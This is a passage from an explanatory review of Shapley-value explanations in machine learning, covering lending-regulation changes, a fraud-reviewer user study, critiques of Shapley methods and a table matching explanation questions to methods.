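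The 2026 rule does affect the use of explanations to find whether a score is related to a protected attribute through other features. Regulation B no longer treats a neutral policy as discriminatory just because it has unequal effects, so such a finding matters less under this regulation than it did. The regulation still prohibits proxies that a lender designs or applies in order to disadvantage a protected group. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that claims about unequal effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and that state laws are unchanged.

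Some states also have their own disclosure rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors. A bank can list those data without calculating any attributions, so the requirement favours neither conditional nor marginal Shapley values.

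### Eight kinds of explanation for fraud reviewers

An explanation can answer the right question and still not help its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight kinds of Shapley value on 37 people, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The cases came from one dataset of real card payments, some of them fraudulent, and four others covering maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

Besides the marginal and conditional versions, the researchers tested uniform sampling and the product version, which draws each unknown feature separately. Two versions used fixed baselines, one of zeros and one of averages. A counterfactual version used baselines made by altering cases so that their predictions changed, and a filtered version used only background cases whose predictions fell within a chosen range.

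Reviewers saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, with short, automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether each case was risky, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each reviewer saw different versions in random order without knowing which was which.

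The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than for the average explanation.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Product | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
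| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out useful effects. The standard error for the conditional version implies a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval is consistent with their being right 73 to 85 percent of the time with one.

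Confidence rose with every version, most clearly with the conditional and counterfactual versions and the baseline of averages. The increase for marginal values could have been due to chance. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying, but a more direct test of this bias would check whether explanations make reviewers accept more of the model's mistakes.

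Reviewers rated the product version clearest, and it was the only one they rated significantly clearer than average. Judging by the standard errors, its lead over the marginal and conditional versions could still be due to chance. Those two had almost the same clarity rating.

The comparison also used less accurate estimates of conditional values than of marginal ones. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more precise calculation an average of 80 percent of the time for marginal values but only 63 percent for conditional values, so reviewers shown conditional values often saw the wrong feature at the top of the chart.

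Standard automated tests of explanations did not predict what the reviewers thought of them. One test removes features in order of importance, much as the loan experiment did, and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Marginal and conditional values both averaged 0.16 on this test. Reviewers also tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

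Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company with a commercial interest in the subject. However, the main finding does little to promote explanations, and the researchers published the review data so others can check it. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so people without this background might respond differently.

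### Doubts about using Shapley values at all

The dispute over value functions matters less if Shapley values are the wrong tool for these tasks. Kumar and colleagues argue that they are poorly suited to three common purposes: helping people change an outcome, explaining why it happened, and judging whether a model is acceptable.

Their example of the first purpose has a single feature, so the marginal and conditional values are the same. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Since x is above average and its Shapley value is positive, the person might try to raise x further to get a higher score. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change in x would lower it.

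Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies several independent features, each with a mean of zero. Shapley's rule always gives these features equal values. With three features at 4, 1 and 0.5, the output is 2 and each feature gets 0.67. Kumar and colleagues regard this as uninformative, but that depends on which change to the features is being considered. Resetting any one feature to zero would lower the output to 0, so equal values are reasonable for that change. But equal values don't show that adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 0.5, while adding 1 to the third would raise it by 4.

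For the second purpose, Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, and mention only a few causes. For example, suppose a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would have been normal without it, whereas neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing the credit among all three causes. However, when this beetle is compared with one that has none of the three, Shapley's rule gives the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6. This ranking agrees with people's preference, even if the explanation includes more causes than they would mention.

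There is more evidence for their doubts about the third purpose. They cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a 2018 study by Passi and Jackson, managers accepted a model as useful because its most important features matched their expectations. A 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Choosing a better value function would not by itself prevent these mistakes.

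Kumar and colleagues call for methods that start from specific uses and take account of the people involved. They agree with Chen, Janizek and colleagues that the use should come first, but are much less confident that some version of Shapley values will suit it.

### Choosing the question before the method

According to Watson, the marginal, conditional and causal distributions are each "the right answer to a different question". Before choosing a distribution, a user should therefore decide what they want to know, including which alternative outcome to compare with and which features to hold fixed.

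Watson illustrates this with 189 borderline applicants in a German credit dataset. The model gave them a 70 to 74 percent chance of success, below the 74 percent needed for approval. The average for all applicants was 70 percent, so ordinary Shapley values would explain why these people did slightly better than average, not why they were refused. For one applicant at 73 percent, Watson used successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics as the comparison group. Among the features she was willing to change, the length of her loan counted against her most, at about twice the group's average.

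Watson goes further by letting people's preferences help choose the comparison group. In one example, two imaginary patients have identical medical records and a high predicted risk that their diabetes will get worse. One would rather eat less fat and the other fewer carbohydrates. Because these preferences lead to different comparison groups, body mass index gets 95 points and blood pressure 29 for the first patient, but 43 and 67 for the second. Each explanation can be correct for its own group, but a patient's taste in food does not change what the model does. Showing each patient both explanations would let them choose a diet without hiding the alternative.

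This freedom also lets users search for a group that gives a convenient answer. Watson acknowledges the risk and responds that some searches will find no suitable cases, that results from small groups should come with a warning about their uncertainty, and that users should state their choices openly. Openness matters most when the group is chosen by a lender who has to justify a refusal.

*Shapley Explanations* proposes a simpler scheme that uses marginal values for questions about the model, conditional values for questions about associations in the world, and causal values for questions about the effects of real changes. It places asymmetric values in none of these categories because they use a causal order but do not generally measure causal effects. The scheme is a useful starting point, although conditional values answer questions about associations in the world only if the model is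 accurate.

The table combines these proposals with the results for particular uses. Some of the questions do not need Shapley values.

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model respond to in this case? | Marginal values | The background data and unrealistic altered rows can affect the answer |
| What reasons should a US lender give for a refusal? | Marginal values, or the scorecard comparisons in the official comments | The comparison group can change the main reason |
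| What would the model predict if one entry changed? | A run of the model on the altered record | The person may be unable to change that entry alone |
| How would a real change in someone's life affect the prediction? | A causal model of the features | The data alone rarely show what causes what |
| Which features carry information about the prediction? | Conditional values | The model may not use those features |
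| Which genes should a laboratory test next? | Conditional values of a Lasso, or marginal values of an Elastic Net | Genes that are only correlated with a cause can rank highly |
| Why is this case an outlier? | Conditional values | Errors in the estimated distributions can change the ranking |
| Do predictions differ between protected groups? | A comparison of the groups' predictions | A difference does not show which features produce it |
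| Does an explanation help people make better decisions? | A trial that includes a group without explanations | Confidence and clarity can rise without any gain in accuracy |
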